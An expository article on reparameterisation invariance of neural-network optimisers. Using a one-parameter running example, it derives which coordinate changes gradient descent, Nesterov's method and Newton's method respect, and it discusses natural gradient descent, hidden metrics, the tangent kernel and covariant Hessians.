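# Reparameterisation invariance of neural-network optimisers: which standard training algorithms are natural, and why natural gradient descent is

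## Parameters, gradients and changes of coordinates

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm, or optimiser, searches for parameter values that make the function do its job well. Different parameters can describe the same family of functions. For example, an engineer could store ten times a weight, or the logarithm of a positive weight, and change the network's formula to match. With most standard algorithms, the sequence of functions that training passes through depends on which description the engineer picked. Independence from this choice is usually called reparameterisation invariance, and algorithms have it to different degrees. Natural gradient descent, which Shun'ichi Amari proposed in 1998, is the best-known invariant algorithm, though its invariance is exact only in the limit of small steps.

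Write θ for the whole list of parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network with those parameters does on its training data. A training step replaces θ by θ + Δθ, and Δθ is the update. Write p for the list of partial derivatives of the loss, p₁ = ∂L/∂θ₁, p₂ = ∂L/∂θ₂ and so on, which give the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter grows. Programmers call this list the gradient. Gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, steps against it:

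Δθ = −η p

The learning rate η is a small positive number that the engineer chooses. Adam, Newton's method and the other algorithms in later sections compute Δθ in more elaborate ways.

A reparameterisation is a smooth, smoothly invertible change of coordinates θ̄ = g(θ), where a bar marks anything written in the new coordinates. The network's outputs and loss stay the same, so the loss as a function of the new parameters is L̄(θ̄) = L(g⁻¹(θ̄)). Such changes are routine in practice. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) mentions storing a variance as its logarithm, and weight normalisation, which describes a weight vector by its length and direction. The choice of coordinates affects training even in tiny problems. In *Decoupling Gradient-Like Learning Rules from Representations*, gradient descent fits a normal distribution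 to 100,000 samples, and it passes through a different sequence of distributions if the second parameter is the variance instead of the standard deviation.

### How updates and derivatives transform

Suppose the parameters move along some path θ(t). In the new coordinates the path is g(θ(t)), and the chain rule gives its velocity as dθ̄/dt = A dθ/dt. Here A is the Jacobian of g, the matrix with entries Aᵢⱼ = ∂θ̄ᵢ/∂θⱼ. A small update therefore transforms as

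Δθ̄ = A Δθ

This is exact when g is linear. When g is nonlinear, it holds only to first order in the size of the update.

The derivatives need a separate calculation. Both descriptions assign the same loss to the same network, so L(θ) = L̄(g(θ)). Differentiating both sides with respect to θⱼ gives pⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ p̄ᵢ, or p = Aᵀp̄ in matrix form. Solving for the new derivatives,

p̄ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ p

So A multiplies updates, and its inverse transpose multiplies derivatives. For example, if a new coordinate is twice the old one, the same move is twice as large in the new coordinate, and the derivative is half as large because each new unit covers half the distance.

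Geometers keep separate words for the two. An update is a tangent vector, a direction of movement. The list p is a cotangent vector: a linear function that takes a direction and returns a rate of change. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, read this off the Taylor expansion L(θ + Δθ) = L(θ) + pᵀΔθ + …, where the only thing p does is turn an update into a number. That number is the same in all coordinates, since

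p̄ᵀΔθ̄ = pᵀA⁻¹AΔθ = pᵀΔθ

It had better be. How much the loss is about to change is a fact about the network, whatever labels its parameters carry.

### The running example

The derivations use one small example, a "network" with a single parameter θ whose output is θ. The target is 0, the loss is L = θ²/2, and the current parameter value is θ = 2. Three charts (choices of coordinates) describe this network: θ, 10θ, and the natural logarithm log θ. The logarithm is defined only for positive θ, so that chart includes only networks with positive output, and the minimum at θ = 0 lies at minus infinity.

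| | Chart θ | Chart 10θ | Chart log θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | 2 | 20 | 0.693 |
| Formula for the loss | θ²/2 | θ̄²/200 | exp(2θ̄)/2 |
| Value of the loss | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Jacobian A | 1 | 10 | 1/θ = 0.5 |
| Derivative of the loss | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| A move of −0.5 in θ, to first order | −0.5 | −5 | −0.25 |
| Derivative times move | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The derivative varies by a factor of twenty across the three charts, although the network is the same. The product pᵀΔθ, in the last row, is the same in all three. The chart 10θ has a constant Jacobian, so it tests how an algorithm responds to a change of scale. In the chart log θ, the Jacobian varies with θ, which exposes algorithms that handle linear changes of coordinates but fail on nonlinear ones. This example can't test rotations, which need at least two parameters.

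### The unstated choice in gradient descent

Gradient descent computes θ − ηp, which subtracts a multiple of the cotangent vector p from the position θ, although only a tangent vector can move a position. A computer can still do the subtraction because it stores θ and p as lists of numbers of equal length.

The problem shows up in the units. If θ is in metres, an update must be in metres too, but a derivative of the loss is in units of loss per metre. Subtracting η times the derivative from θ therefore makes sense only if η is in square metres per unit of loss. We can give η those units when there is only one parameter, but no single choice works for several parameters with different units. *Chapter 3* of Grosse's (2021) course notes on neural network training gives the example of a linear regression that predicts dollars from a time in minutes and a length in feet. The first weight is in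 dollars per minute and the second in dollars per foot, so the single learning rate would need two different units at once.

Grosse then expresses the time in seconds instead of minutes. The input becomes 60 times larger, and a weight 60 times smaller gives identical predictions. If the derivative in minutes is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight changes by −0.02. In seconds, the derivative is 120 and the new weight changes by −1.2, which is −72 when converted back to the old units. The effective learning rate has grown by a factor of 3600 because the derivative and the conversion each contribute a factor of 60.

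*ADADELTA* (2012) proposed an adaptive learning-rate method designed so that its updates have the same units as the parameters. The paper pointed out that this holds for the updates of Newton's method but not for those of gradient descent. Checking units is useful, but it only tests how a method responds to the scale of each parameter separately. Passing does not guarantee invariance under coordinate changes that mix parameters or are nonlinear.

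A rule for converting cotangent vectors into tangent vectors would make the subtraction legitimate. *Practical Riemannian Neural Networks* (2016) gives the standard rule, which is to choose an inner product ⟨·,·⟩ on directions and define the gradient as the unique vector ∇L for which ⟨∇L, v⟩ equals pᵀv for every direction v. Different inner products yield different vectors, so using the raw list p as the vector assumes a particular inner product. According to *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013), this amounts to deciding implicitly that the chosen parameters form an orthonormal basis, so that unit changes in different parameters are equally long and perpendicular to each other. In the regression above, a change of one dollar per minute would count as equal in length to a change of one dollar per foot. The update needs a metric, which is an inner product that transforms along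 with the coordinates, and natural gradient descent takes its metric from the network's outputs.

Bernstein and Newhouse also say that the usual line of code, weights minus learning rate times gradient, fails a "type check", but their concern is that the loss may curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, and that the raw derivatives may not be scaled to match. This is separate from the problem of coordinate dependence, because an optimiser could handle uneven curvature well in one fixed set of coordinates and still depend heavily on the choice of coordinates.

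### Equivariance, its group and the flow

To say precisely what coordinate independence means, compare two routes from the same starting point.

```
   θ   ──── step in θ ────▶   θ_new
   │                            │
   g                            g
   ▼                            ▼
   θ̄   ──── step in θ̄ ────▶   θ̄_new
```

One route takes a training step in the old coordinates and then translates the result. The other translates first and then steps. Let U be the map that performs one step in the old coordinates. Let Ū be the same algorithm in the new ones, with the same formula and the same learning rate, applied to the carried-over loss L̄ (and to the carried-over model, if the algorithm looks inside it). The algorithm is equivariant under g if both routes end at the same place,

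g(U(θ)) = Ū(g(θ))

for every starting point and every loss. Repeating the argument step by step, the two runs then describe the same network for as long as training lasts. The parameters change with the coordinates and the trained functions do not, which is why some authors call the same property invariance.

Many algorithms also keep a memory, such as a running average of past gradients, and the comparison is only fair if this memory is transformed too. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition for rotations of a factored weight matrix. There must be some transformation of the internal state such that runs started from matching parameters and matching states still match at every later step. For plain momentum under a rotation R, the stored vector must also be rotated by R, as *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated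 Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) notes.

If the learning rate η were not held fixed, an engineer who switched from minutes to seconds could retune it to compensate. But *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that when different coordinates have different scalings, no single learning rate can in general restore all their relative speeds. A separate rate for each coordinate could do so, but choosing those rates would amount to specifying a metric by hand.

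The equivariance group of an algorithm is the set of all reparameterisations under which it is equivariant. This set is a mathematical group. It contains the identity, stacking one square diagram below another shows that it is closed under composition, and reading a square from bottom to top shows that it contains inverses. A larger group means that fewer choices of coordinates can affect training. Goodbrake (2023), in *Unnatural Algorithms in Machine Learning*, works out these groups for several standard algorithms.

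Whichever algorithm is used, finite steps introduce a discrepancy under a nonlinear change of coordinates, because a straight move in θ is not straight in log θ. In the running example, a move of −0.5 takes θ from 2 to 1.5. To first order, the same move in the logarithmic chart is −0.25, which takes θ to 2·exp(−0.25) ≈ 1.558. Even a perfectly transformed update therefore ends at a slightly different point. With a step ten times smaller, the two results are 1.95 and about 1.9506, so the gap is nearly a hundred times smaller. Covering the same distance takes ten times as many steps, but the accumulated error still falls by roughly a factor of ten.

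The clean object to study is therefore the flow, the differential equation that an algorithm approaches as its learning rate goes to zero. For gradient descent, dividing the update by η and taking the limit gives

dθ/dt = −p

where t adds up the learning rates of the steps so far. The overview of the 2018 paper *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* observes that the two sides of this equation obey different transformation laws, a tangent vector on the left and a cotangent vector on the right. Small steps cure the curvature error and leave this mismatch untouched. Goodbrake extends the idea to algorithms with momentum by treating position and velocity together as one state, whose transformation follows from the chain rule, and warns that other settings may have to change along with the learning rate for a limit to exist. An algorithm is natural, in Goodbrake's sense,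 if its flow is equivariant under every smooth reparameterisation.

### Relabelling and parameter symmetry

Parameter symmetries are easy to confuse with changes of coordinates. A parameter symmetry moves the weights to a different point in the same coordinates, where the network computes the same function, whereas a reparameterisation keeps the same network and changes only the coordinates that describe it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries. One is swapping two hidden neurons together with all their connections. Another applies to neurons with the ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs through and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Attention layers have similar symmetries, such as doubling a query matrix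 while halving its key matrix.

Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish a relabelling, which involves two parameter spaces and two loss functions, L and L̄, from a symmetry, which involves one of each. In the running example, log θ is a relabelling but not a symmetry, because moving the parameter from 2 to 0.693 without changing the formula would change the network's output to 0.693.

An equivariant algorithm nevertheless handles both in the same way, and the proof is short. Let S be a smooth symmetry, so that L(S(θ)) = L(θ) for every θ. Treat S as if it were a relabelling, θ̄ = S(θ). The carried-over loss is L̄(θ̄) = L(S⁻¹(θ̄)), which by the symmetry is just L(θ̄), and the carried-over model is likewise the original one. The algorithm in the "new" coordinates is then the very same algorithm on the very same problem, so Ū = U, and the equivariance condition becomes

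S(U(θ)) = U(S(θ))

After every step, the parameters of the run that started at S(θ) equal S applied to the parameters of the run that started at θ, and the two networks compute the same function.

This makes part of the theory easy to test without rewriting a network in new coordinates. An experimenter can transform the weights by a symmetry, check that the predictions are unchanged, resume training and see whether the two copies stay equivalent. The gradients at the two points will usually differ, and the second transformation law gives the difference. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) applies this law to paired matrices. If one matrix is multiplied by c and its partner is divided by c, the first one's gradient is divided by c and the second one's is multiplied by c. For the copies to stay equivalent, the optimiser has to turn the smaller gradient into the larger update.

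Zhao and colleagues use a weaker condition, which is sometimes more relevant. They allow the symmetry relating the two runs at the end of training to differ from the one relating their starting points. The final weights may then not match under S even though the networks compute the same function, so someone comparing raw weights could wrongly conclude that the trained networks differ.

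## Proof for gradient descent: only rotations, reflections and shifts are respected

Gradient descent is not equivariant under most changes of coordinates, including both of those in the running example. A short calculation finds the few that it does respect. Start from the flow dθ/dt = −p and translate it into new coordinates θ̄ = g(θ). A velocity is a tangent vector, so the Jacobian A multiplies it and dθ̄/dt = −Ap. Replacing p by Aᵀp̄ puts everything in the new coordinates:

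dθ̄/dt = −AAᵀp̄

An engineer who had used the new coordinates from the start would have run gradient descent on L̄ and followed a simpler equation:

dθ̄/dt = −p̄

The two flows agree wherever AAᵀp̄ = p̄. This can hold by chance for one loss, but equivariance requires it for every loss, and at any point we can choose a linear loss with whatever derivatives we like. So AAᵀ must leave every vector unchanged, which means that AAᵀ = I at every point. Goodbrake derives the same condition and adds that it applies to every algorithm whose small-step limit is gradient flow.

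In the running example at θ = 2, the numbers are as follows.

| | Chart θ | Chart 10θ | Chart log θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian A | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Original flow, carried over: −AAᵀp̄ | −2 | −20 | −1 |
| Gradient flow started afresh: −p̄ | −2 | −0.2 | −4 |
| Fresh flow, converted back to θ | −2 | −0.02 | −8 |

The last row gives the speed at which the network's output moves, which varies by a factor of 400 across the charts. The gap also changes during training. Solving the three equations gives θ = 2exp(−t) in the chart θ, 2exp(−t/100) in the chart 10θ, and 2/√(1 + 8t) in the chart log θ. The output takes a time of about 4.6, 460 and 1250 respectively to fall from 2 to 0.02. Training in the logarithmic chart starts fastest and finishes slowest because the output's velocity there is −θ³.

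With one parameter, all three runs pass through the same networks, but with two or more, reparameterising can also change the direction of training. Take the loss (θ₁² + θ₂²)/2 at the point (2, 2), where gradient flow moves straight towards the minimum with velocity (−2, −2). If we store 10θ₁ instead of θ₁, the velocity in the original coordinates becomes (−0.02, −2), so training brings θ₂ close to zero before θ₁ has changed much.

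Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, compare gradient descent to a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line perpendicular to the contours on a map. If the map is sheared, this method gives a different route on the ground than an accurate map would. On a loss with several valleys, the two routes may also end in different places. *An Elementary Introduction to Information Geometry* notes that gradient descent in different coordinates may reach different stationary points.

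### Why the change of coordinates must be rigid

A matrix with AAᵀ = I is orthogonal, meaning that it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Although the condition applies at each point separately, a map that rotates different parts of parameter space by different amounts does not satisfy it. For example, a swirl that turns points near the origin further than distant ones makes neighbouring rings slide past each other. This stretches or squashes an arrow that crosses from one ring to the next, so the swirl's Jacobian is not orthogonal.

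Every other attempt fails for the same reason. Goodbrake cites the Mazur-Ulam theorem here, by which any distance-preserving map from one normed vector space onto another is affine, meaning a linear map plus a shift. To use the theorem, we first need to show that g preserves distances. In Euclidean space, the whole argument is short enough to give in full.

1. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every arrow v, since |Av|² = vᵀAᵀAv = |v|². A curve is a chain of tiny arrows, so g preserves the length of every curve.
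2. Join two points x and y by a straight segment. Its image under g is a curve of length |x − y|, so g(x) and g(y) are at most that far apart. The Jacobian of g⁻¹ is orthogonal too, and the same reasoning in reverse shows that they are at least that far apart. So g preserves distances.
3. The image of the segment is now a curve exactly as long as the distance between its ends, and only a straight line is that short. A point 30% of the way from x to y lands 30% of the way from g(x) to g(y). A map with this property for all pairs of points is affine.

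This gives g(θ) = Qθ + c, where Q is a constant orthogonal matrix and c is a constant vector. On a restricted region such as θ > 0, the argument applies in small overlapping neighbourhoods, so Q and c are the same throughout the region. These maps on N parameters form the Euclidean group, E(N), which contains rotations, reflections and shifts, including reorderings and sign flips of the parameters. With a single parameter, the only such maps are θ̄ = ±θ + c.

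For these maps, the equivariance is exact even with large steps. Since p̄ = Qp, a step in the new coordinates ends at θ̄ − ηp̄ = Q(θ − ηp) + c, which is where the map sends the end point of the original step. Castera and Ochs (2024) prove this for shifts, reorderings and orthogonal maps in *From Learning to Optimize to Learning Optimization Algorithms*. They include these equivariances in a list of properties of classical optimisers that they want optimisers designed by machine learning to share.

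Finite steps also give a quicker proof that nothing else works. Equivariance at a fixed learning rate η requires

g(θ − ηp) = g(θ) − η(A⁻¹)ᵀp

for every possible p, where A is the Jacobian at θ. Hold θ still and vary p. The right-hand side is affine in p, so g must be affine, with matrix (A⁻¹)ᵀ. But the matrix of an affine map is its Jacobian, so A = (A⁻¹)ᵀ, which is AAᵀ = I again. No geometry needed!

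### What the learning rate can absorb

Uniform rescaling, θ̄ = cθ, is the mildest failure of invariance. Here AAᵀ = c²I, so multiplying the learning rate by c² recovers the original run exactly. For example, if θ̄ = 10θ, a learning rate of 100 in θ̄ gives the same run as a learning rate of 1 in θ. The factor of 3600 in Grosse's regression was the same effect for a single weight, with c = 1/60.

For the logarithmic chart, the same correction would be a learning rate of η/θ², which is η/4 at θ = 2 and 2500η at θ = 0.02. Gradient descent with a rate that depends on the current parameter is a different algorithm. With several parameters, even a varying rate is usually not enough, because multiplying a step by a single number leaves its direction unchanged. A varying rate can work only if AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity at every point, which means that g preserves angles.

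### The objection that gradient descent has a hidden metric

Kristiadi and colleagues think the comparison above is unfair to gradient descent. On their account, the real equation is

dθ/dt = −G⁻¹p

where G is a metric that happens to equal the identity matrix in the original coordinates. People leave it out because multiplying by the identity does nothing, and then they forget to transform it.

A metric has to give the same length to the same update in all coordinates, so ΔθᵀGΔθ must equal Δθ̄ᵀḠΔθ̄. Substituting Δθ̄ = AΔθ gives the transformation law Ḡ = (A⁻¹)ᵀGA⁻¹. If G = I, the inverse of the new metric is AAᵀ, and the flow in the new coordinates is

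dθ̄/dt = −Ḡ⁻¹p̄ = −AAᵀp̄

This is the original flow carried over. In the running example, the metric becomes 0.01 in the chart 10θ and 4 in the chart log θ. Dividing the fresh flows by these numbers gives −20 and −1, which both convert back to −2 in θ.

The calculation is correct for every smooth reparameterisation, and it still holds if any other positive definite matrix replaces I. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore prove that every preconditioned gradient flow is equivariant if one treats its preconditioner as an inverse metric and transforms it accordingly. They conclude that invariance by itself is no reason to prefer natural gradient descent.

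Kristiadi and colleagues also explain why this invariance isn't seen in practice. Libraries such as PyTorch compute derivatives by the chain rule, which turns p into p̄ correctly, but they don't keep track of the identity matrix that gradient descent implicitly uses as its metric. Rerunning gradient descent in new coordinates therefore amounts to replacing the metric I by AᵀA in the old ones. For the logarithmic chart, AᵀA is 1/θ². This metric measures proportional changes, so a move from 2 to 1 is as long as a move from 0.02 to 0.01. They suggest extending the libraries to keep track of metrics.

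Some engineers, however, want the metric to change. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that weight normalisation, which people use because it can speed up training, breaks the transformation rules on purpose. They describe such tricks as a search for a better metric. If gradient descent transformed its metric along with the weights, rewriting the weights as a length and a direction would not change the flow.

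### The tangent kernel argument

Bai, Rosenberg and Xu (2025) defend the ordinary gradient differently in *Generalized Tangent Kernel*. They look for a geometry on functions, instead of parameters, in which gradient descent is already steepest descent. The central step is in an earlier version of the paper, *A Geometric Understanding of Natural Gradient* (2022).

Consider a network f with one output, and let bᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ be the rate at which its output on input x changes as parameter i grows. Each bᵢ is itself a function of x. The neural tangent kernel combines them:

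K(x, x′) = Σᵢ bᵢ(x) bᵢ(x′)

Under gradient flow, K(x, x′) determines how strongly the error on a training input x′ moves the output on x. A kernel of this kind also defines an inner product on the functions that one can build by adding up multiples of the bᵢ. The defining rule is that the inner product of K(x, ·) with any such function h returns the value h(x). Setting h = bⱼ gives

bⱼ(x) = Σᵢ bᵢ(x) ⟨bᵢ, bⱼ⟩

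If the bᵢ are linearly independent, this can hold for every x only if they are orthonormal, meaning that ⟨bᵢ, bⱼ⟩ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. This is exactly the condition under which the list of partial derivatives is the true gradient.

This inner product covers only the directions in which the network can move. For the remaining directions in function space, the 2022 version keeps the existing metric. The 2025 version extends the kernel to a Generalised Tangent Kernel, which it uses to define a metric on the entire function space. Bai and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed parameterisation, the standard gradient is as "natural" as the natural gradient in capturing the structure of the network's functions.

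The restriction to a fixed parameterisation matters a great deal, because the theorem holds in every chart but gives a different geometry in each, on the same set of functions. In the running example the output is θ, so b is 1 in the chart θ, 0.1 in the chart 10θ and 2 in the chart log θ. The kernel, b², is therefore 1, 0.01 and 4. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 2 in every chart, and multiplying it by minus the kernel gives the same three speeds as before, −2, −0.02 and −8.

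The 2022 version acknowledges that doubling all the coordinates cuts the kernel to a quarter, and that a metric carried from parameters to functions is useful only if we do not allow changes of coordinates. It prefers metrics carried from functions to parameters. These have the further advantage that the metric on the original parameters stays the same if we embed the network in a larger one with extra parameters, whereas a metric carried from parameters to functions generally bears no relation to its counterpart in the larger network.

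### Who chose the identity matrix?

Neither defence contradicts the Euclidean group result. The disagreement is about what we may carry over when we change coordinates. Under the definition of equivariance, we carry over only the loss and the model. Kristiadi and colleagues also carry over a matrix that records which coordinates came first.

Suppose that one engineer starts with θ and another starts with log θ, and both use gradient descent, which implicitly takes the identity as its metric. If the first engineer later switches to log θ and transforms the metric accordingly, it becomes 4 at the current point, while the second engineer's is still 1. Both engineers are consistent, but they train the same network differently, and nothing about the network or the loss favours either of them. Allowing a carried-over metric also makes the test too easy, since every preconditioned gradient flow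 then passes. Natural gradient descent avoids this disagreement because both engineers can compute its metric from the network's outputs and arrive at the same one.

The same problem affects predictions in theories of the brain. Surace and colleagues describe a 2007 rule, derived by gradient descent with the Euclidean metric, for how a neuron adjusts two parameters of its response curve. In 2013 other researchers used the same cost function with the Fisher metric and predicted different dynamics. Surace and colleagues object that theorists often choose the Euclidean metric inadvertently and so leave out part of the explanation.

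An independent reason to prefer certain coordinates would make the choice of metric less arbitrary. Surace and colleagues mention Weber's law, which treats changes of the same relative size as equivalent and so would suggest a constant metric on a logarithmic scale. They also discuss a model of synapses in which suitably normalised measurements fit the Euclidean metric, though probably not well enough to exclude a metric based on metabolic cost. For artificial networks, Castera and Ochs suggest that the usual coordinates have a clear meaning because each one is a weight, and they regard equivariance under rotations as desirable but not crucial. This is a fair reason not to worry much about arbitrary rotations, but a weaker one for adopting the identity metric.

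An engineer also cannot always get the metric they want by choosing coordinates. New coordinates for N parameters consist of N functions, while Surace and colleagues count N(N + 1)/2 functions in a general metric. With one parameter the numbers match, and suitable coordinates can reproduce any metric. With two parameters the metric already has three functions and the coordinates only two, so for most metrics no choice of coordinates makes plain gradient descent follow the corresponding flow.

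## Proof for Nesterov's and Newton's methods: second derivatives add a term

Gradient descent uses only first derivatives, which transform by a single multiplication. Nesterov's and Newton's methods also use second derivatives. Nesterov's method involves the acceleration of the parameters, and Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian of the loss. Transforming a second derivative requires differentiating the Jacobian A, which adds a term wherever A varies from point to point. This term does not change the equivariance group for Nesterov's method, which is the same as for gradient descent. For Newton's method, the extra term is the only obstacle to equivariance, so the group is larger and includes every invertible linear map.

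### Nesterov's method in small steps

Yurii Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, from 1983, adds momentum to gradient descent. It keeps two points, the parameters θ and a look-ahead point φ, which start in the same place. Step k is

θₖ = φₖ₋₁ − η p(φₖ₋₁)

φₖ = θₖ + (k − 1)/(k + 2) · (θₖ − θₖ₋₁)

The first line is a gradient step from the look-ahead point, and the second moves φ further in the direction of the latest change. Su, Boyd and Candès (2015), in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, derived the flow. Combining the two lines and dividing by √η gives

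(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/√η = (k − 1)/(k + 2) · (θₖ − θₖ₋₁)/√η − √η p(φₖ)

Now suppose that the steps follow a smooth curve θ(t) with t = k√η, and write θ′ and θ″ for its velocity and acceleration. For small η, the quotient on the left is about θ′ + ½√η θ″, the one on the right is about θ′ − ½√η θ″, and the fraction is about 1 − 3√η/t. The velocities cancel, and the terms of order √η leave

θ″ + (3/t)θ′ + p = 0

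The equation describes a ball that starts at rest and rolls on the loss surface, with friction that weakens over time. Su and colleagues prove that for convex losses with a Lipschitz gradient (one whose rate of change is bounded), Nesterov's steps converge to the equation's solution over any fixed stretch of time as η goes to zero. Each step corresponds to a time of √η, compared with η for gradient descent.

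### The acceleration in new coordinates

Let θ̄ = g(θ). Differentiating once gives the familiar law for velocities, and differentiating again gives a longer one for accelerations:

θ̄′ = Aθ′

θ̄″ = Aθ″ + D²g(θ′, θ′)

The i-th entry of the last term is Σⱼₖ (∂²gᵢ/∂θⱼ∂θₖ) θⱼ′θₖ′. This term appears because motion with constant velocity in one chart may not have constant velocity in another. For example, a parameter that passes θ = 2 at a constant velocity of −2 has no acceleration in θ. In log θ, its velocity is −2/θ, which grows in magnitude as θ shrinks, and its acceleration at θ = 2 is −1.

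Substituting θ″ = −(3/t)θ′ − p and p = Aᵀp̄ gives the original flow, carried over to the new coordinates:

θ̄″ = −(3/t)θ̄′ − AAᵀp̄ + D²g(θ′, θ′)

An engineer who had started in the new coordinates would follow

θ̄″ = −(3/t)θ̄′ − p̄

Goodbrake transforms the acceleration as if it were a velocity and so leaves out D²g(θ′, θ′). The conclusion survives the omission. For the two equations to agree, we need

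AAᵀp̄ − p̄ = D²g(θ′, θ′)

for every loss and every velocity. The left side does not depend on the velocity, so we can set θ′ = 0, which makes the right side zero. That leaves AAᵀp̄ = p̄ for every p̄, the same condition as for gradient descent, and it forces g to be a rigid motion. A rigid motion has no second derivatives, so the extra term then vanishes for every other velocity too. The equivariance group is E(N).

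We can set the velocity to zero because every run starts at rest. Su and colleagues show that the curve begins as θ₀ − pt²/8, so the gradient alone determines the first movement. The proof is shorter for finite steps. Since φ₀ = θ₀, Nesterov's first step is a gradient descent step, and we already know which maps gradient descent respects at a fixed learning rate. Nesterov's method also respects rigid motions exactly at every later step, because the look-ahead line is a weighted sum of two points with weights that add up to 1, and every affine map preserves such sums.

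The missing term would matter if the gradient term already transformed correctly, as it does in Goodbrake's proposed accelerated version of natural gradient descent, because g would then not have to be rigid.

Momentum does make the method less sensitive to scale. Su and colleagues note that running the clock c times faster changes the equation in the same way as dividing the loss by c². Nesterov's flow therefore passes through the same networks in the chart 10θ as in the chart θ, but takes 10 times as long, whereas gradient flow takes 100 times as long. By their exact solution for quadratic losses, the output of the running example first reaches the target at t ≈ 3.8 in θ and t ≈ 38 in 10θ, then overshoots in both charts. It can't overshoot in log θ, because that chart has no networks with negative output.

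### Newton's method and the transformed Hessian

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. After a small update, the gradient is approximately p + HΔθ. Newton's method picks the update that makes this approximation zero:

Δθ = −H⁻¹p

In practice one often multiplies the update by a learning rate η, and the flow is dθ/dt = −H⁻¹p.

The inverse Hessian turns a cotangent vector into a tangent vector, as the inverse of a metric does. If H also transformed like a metric, Newton's method would respect every smooth reparameterisation. To find out whether it does, take the law pⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼp̄ᵢ and differentiate it with respect to θₖ. The product rule gives one term from the derivative of p̄ᵢ and another from the derivative of Aᵢⱼ:

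H = AᵀH̄A + Σᵢ p̄ᵢ D²gᵢ

Here D²gᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the i-th new coordinate. Without the sum, this would be the transformation law of a metric. The sum multiplies the second derivatives of g by the gradient, and it is zero for g(θ) = 10θ but not for g(θ) = log θ.

| At θ = 2 | Chart θ | Chart 10θ | Chart log θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the loss | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Second derivative of the loss | 1 | 0.01 | 8 |
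| Newton step | −2 | −20 | −0.5 |
| Newton step converted to θ, to first order | −2 | −2 | −1 |

If the second derivative transformed like a metric, it would be 4 in the logarithmic chart instead of 8, and the step would be right. One full step reaches the minimum in θ and in 10θ. In log θ, each full step multiplies the output by exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so the output takes ten steps to fall from 2 to below 0.02.

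Which maps avoid the problem altogether? Write u = H⁻¹p for the original Newton direction without its minus sign. Carried over to the new coordinates, this direction is Au, and it agrees with the direction computed there only if H̄Au = p̄. Multiplying by Aᵀ and using the transformation law turns this into

(Σᵢ p̄ᵢ D²gᵢ) u = 0

At any point, we can choose a loss with any gradient and any invertible Hessian. If we fix a nonzero gradient and vary the Hessian, the resulting vectors u span the whole space, so the matrix in brackets must be zero. If we then vary the gradient, each D²gᵢ must be zero. A map whose second derivatives are all zero is affine, θ̄ = Aθ + c, where A can now be any constant invertible matrix. Goodbrake reaches the same group by requiring the extra term to vanish for every loss.

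This group contains E(N) as well as rescaling each parameter by a different factor, shearing, and arbitrary linear mixing. For example, switching from minutes to seconds in Grosse's regression does not affect Newton's method.

### Affine equivariance is exact at any step size

For an affine change of coordinates we do not need the limit of small steps. With A constant, H̄ = (A⁻¹)ᵀHA⁻¹ and p̄ = (A⁻¹)ᵀp, so

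H̄⁻¹p̄ = AH⁻¹Aᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀp = AH⁻¹p

A step in the new coordinates then ends at

θ̄ − ηH̄⁻¹p̄ = A(θ − ηH⁻¹p) + c

which is exactly where the map sends the end of the original step. Grosse, in *Second-Order Optimization*, gives this proof for any learning rate and extends it by induction to whole runs. *SANIA* (2023) does the same for a version of Newton's method whose step size changes from step to step. This works as long as the two runs use the same sequence of step sizes.

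Under a nonlinear map, the extra term adds an error to the usual discrepancy from finite steps. This error shrinks near most minima because the extra term is proportional to the gradient. A footnote in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* points out that without a metric, the Hessian has a coordinate-independent meaning only at local optima. The running example does not show this effect because its minimum lies at minus infinity in log θ. If the target moves from 0 to 1, the loss becomes (θ − 1)²/2. At θ = 2, Newton's step is then −1 in the chart θ, while the step in the logarithmic chart converts to −0.67. At θ = 1.01, the two steps are −0.01 and −0.0099.

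### A connection cancels the extra term

The extra term arises because a second derivative compares the components of the gradient at neighbouring points. In curved coordinates, these components can change simply because the coordinate lines bend or spread out. A connection supplies coefficients Γᵏᵢⱼ that account for this part of the change. Subtracting it gives the covariant Hessian:

Cᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ − Σₖ Γᵏᵢⱼ pₖ

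Let Γᵏ be the matrix with entries Γᵏᵢⱼ. Under a change of coordinates, the coefficients of a connection follow the rule

AᵀΓ̄ⁱA = Σₖ AᵢₖΓᵏ − D²gᵢ

The second derivatives of g appear here too, and when we form C̄ in the new coordinates, they cancel the ones in the Hessian. This leaves C = AᵀC̄A, the transformation law of a metric. Kristiadi and colleagues carry out this cancellation in an appendix, writing the rule in terms of the inverse map. The flow dθ/dt = −C⁻¹p is therefore equivariant under every smooth reparameterisation wherever C is invertible, provided that the connection is carried over to the new coordinates.

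In the running example, suppose the coefficient is 0 in the chart θ, so that the covariant Hessian there is the ordinary one. The rule gives a coefficient of 0 in 10θ and 1 in log θ. The covariant Hessian in log θ is 8 − 1 × 4 = 4, so the step is −1. This converts to −2 in θ, the same result as from the other two charts.

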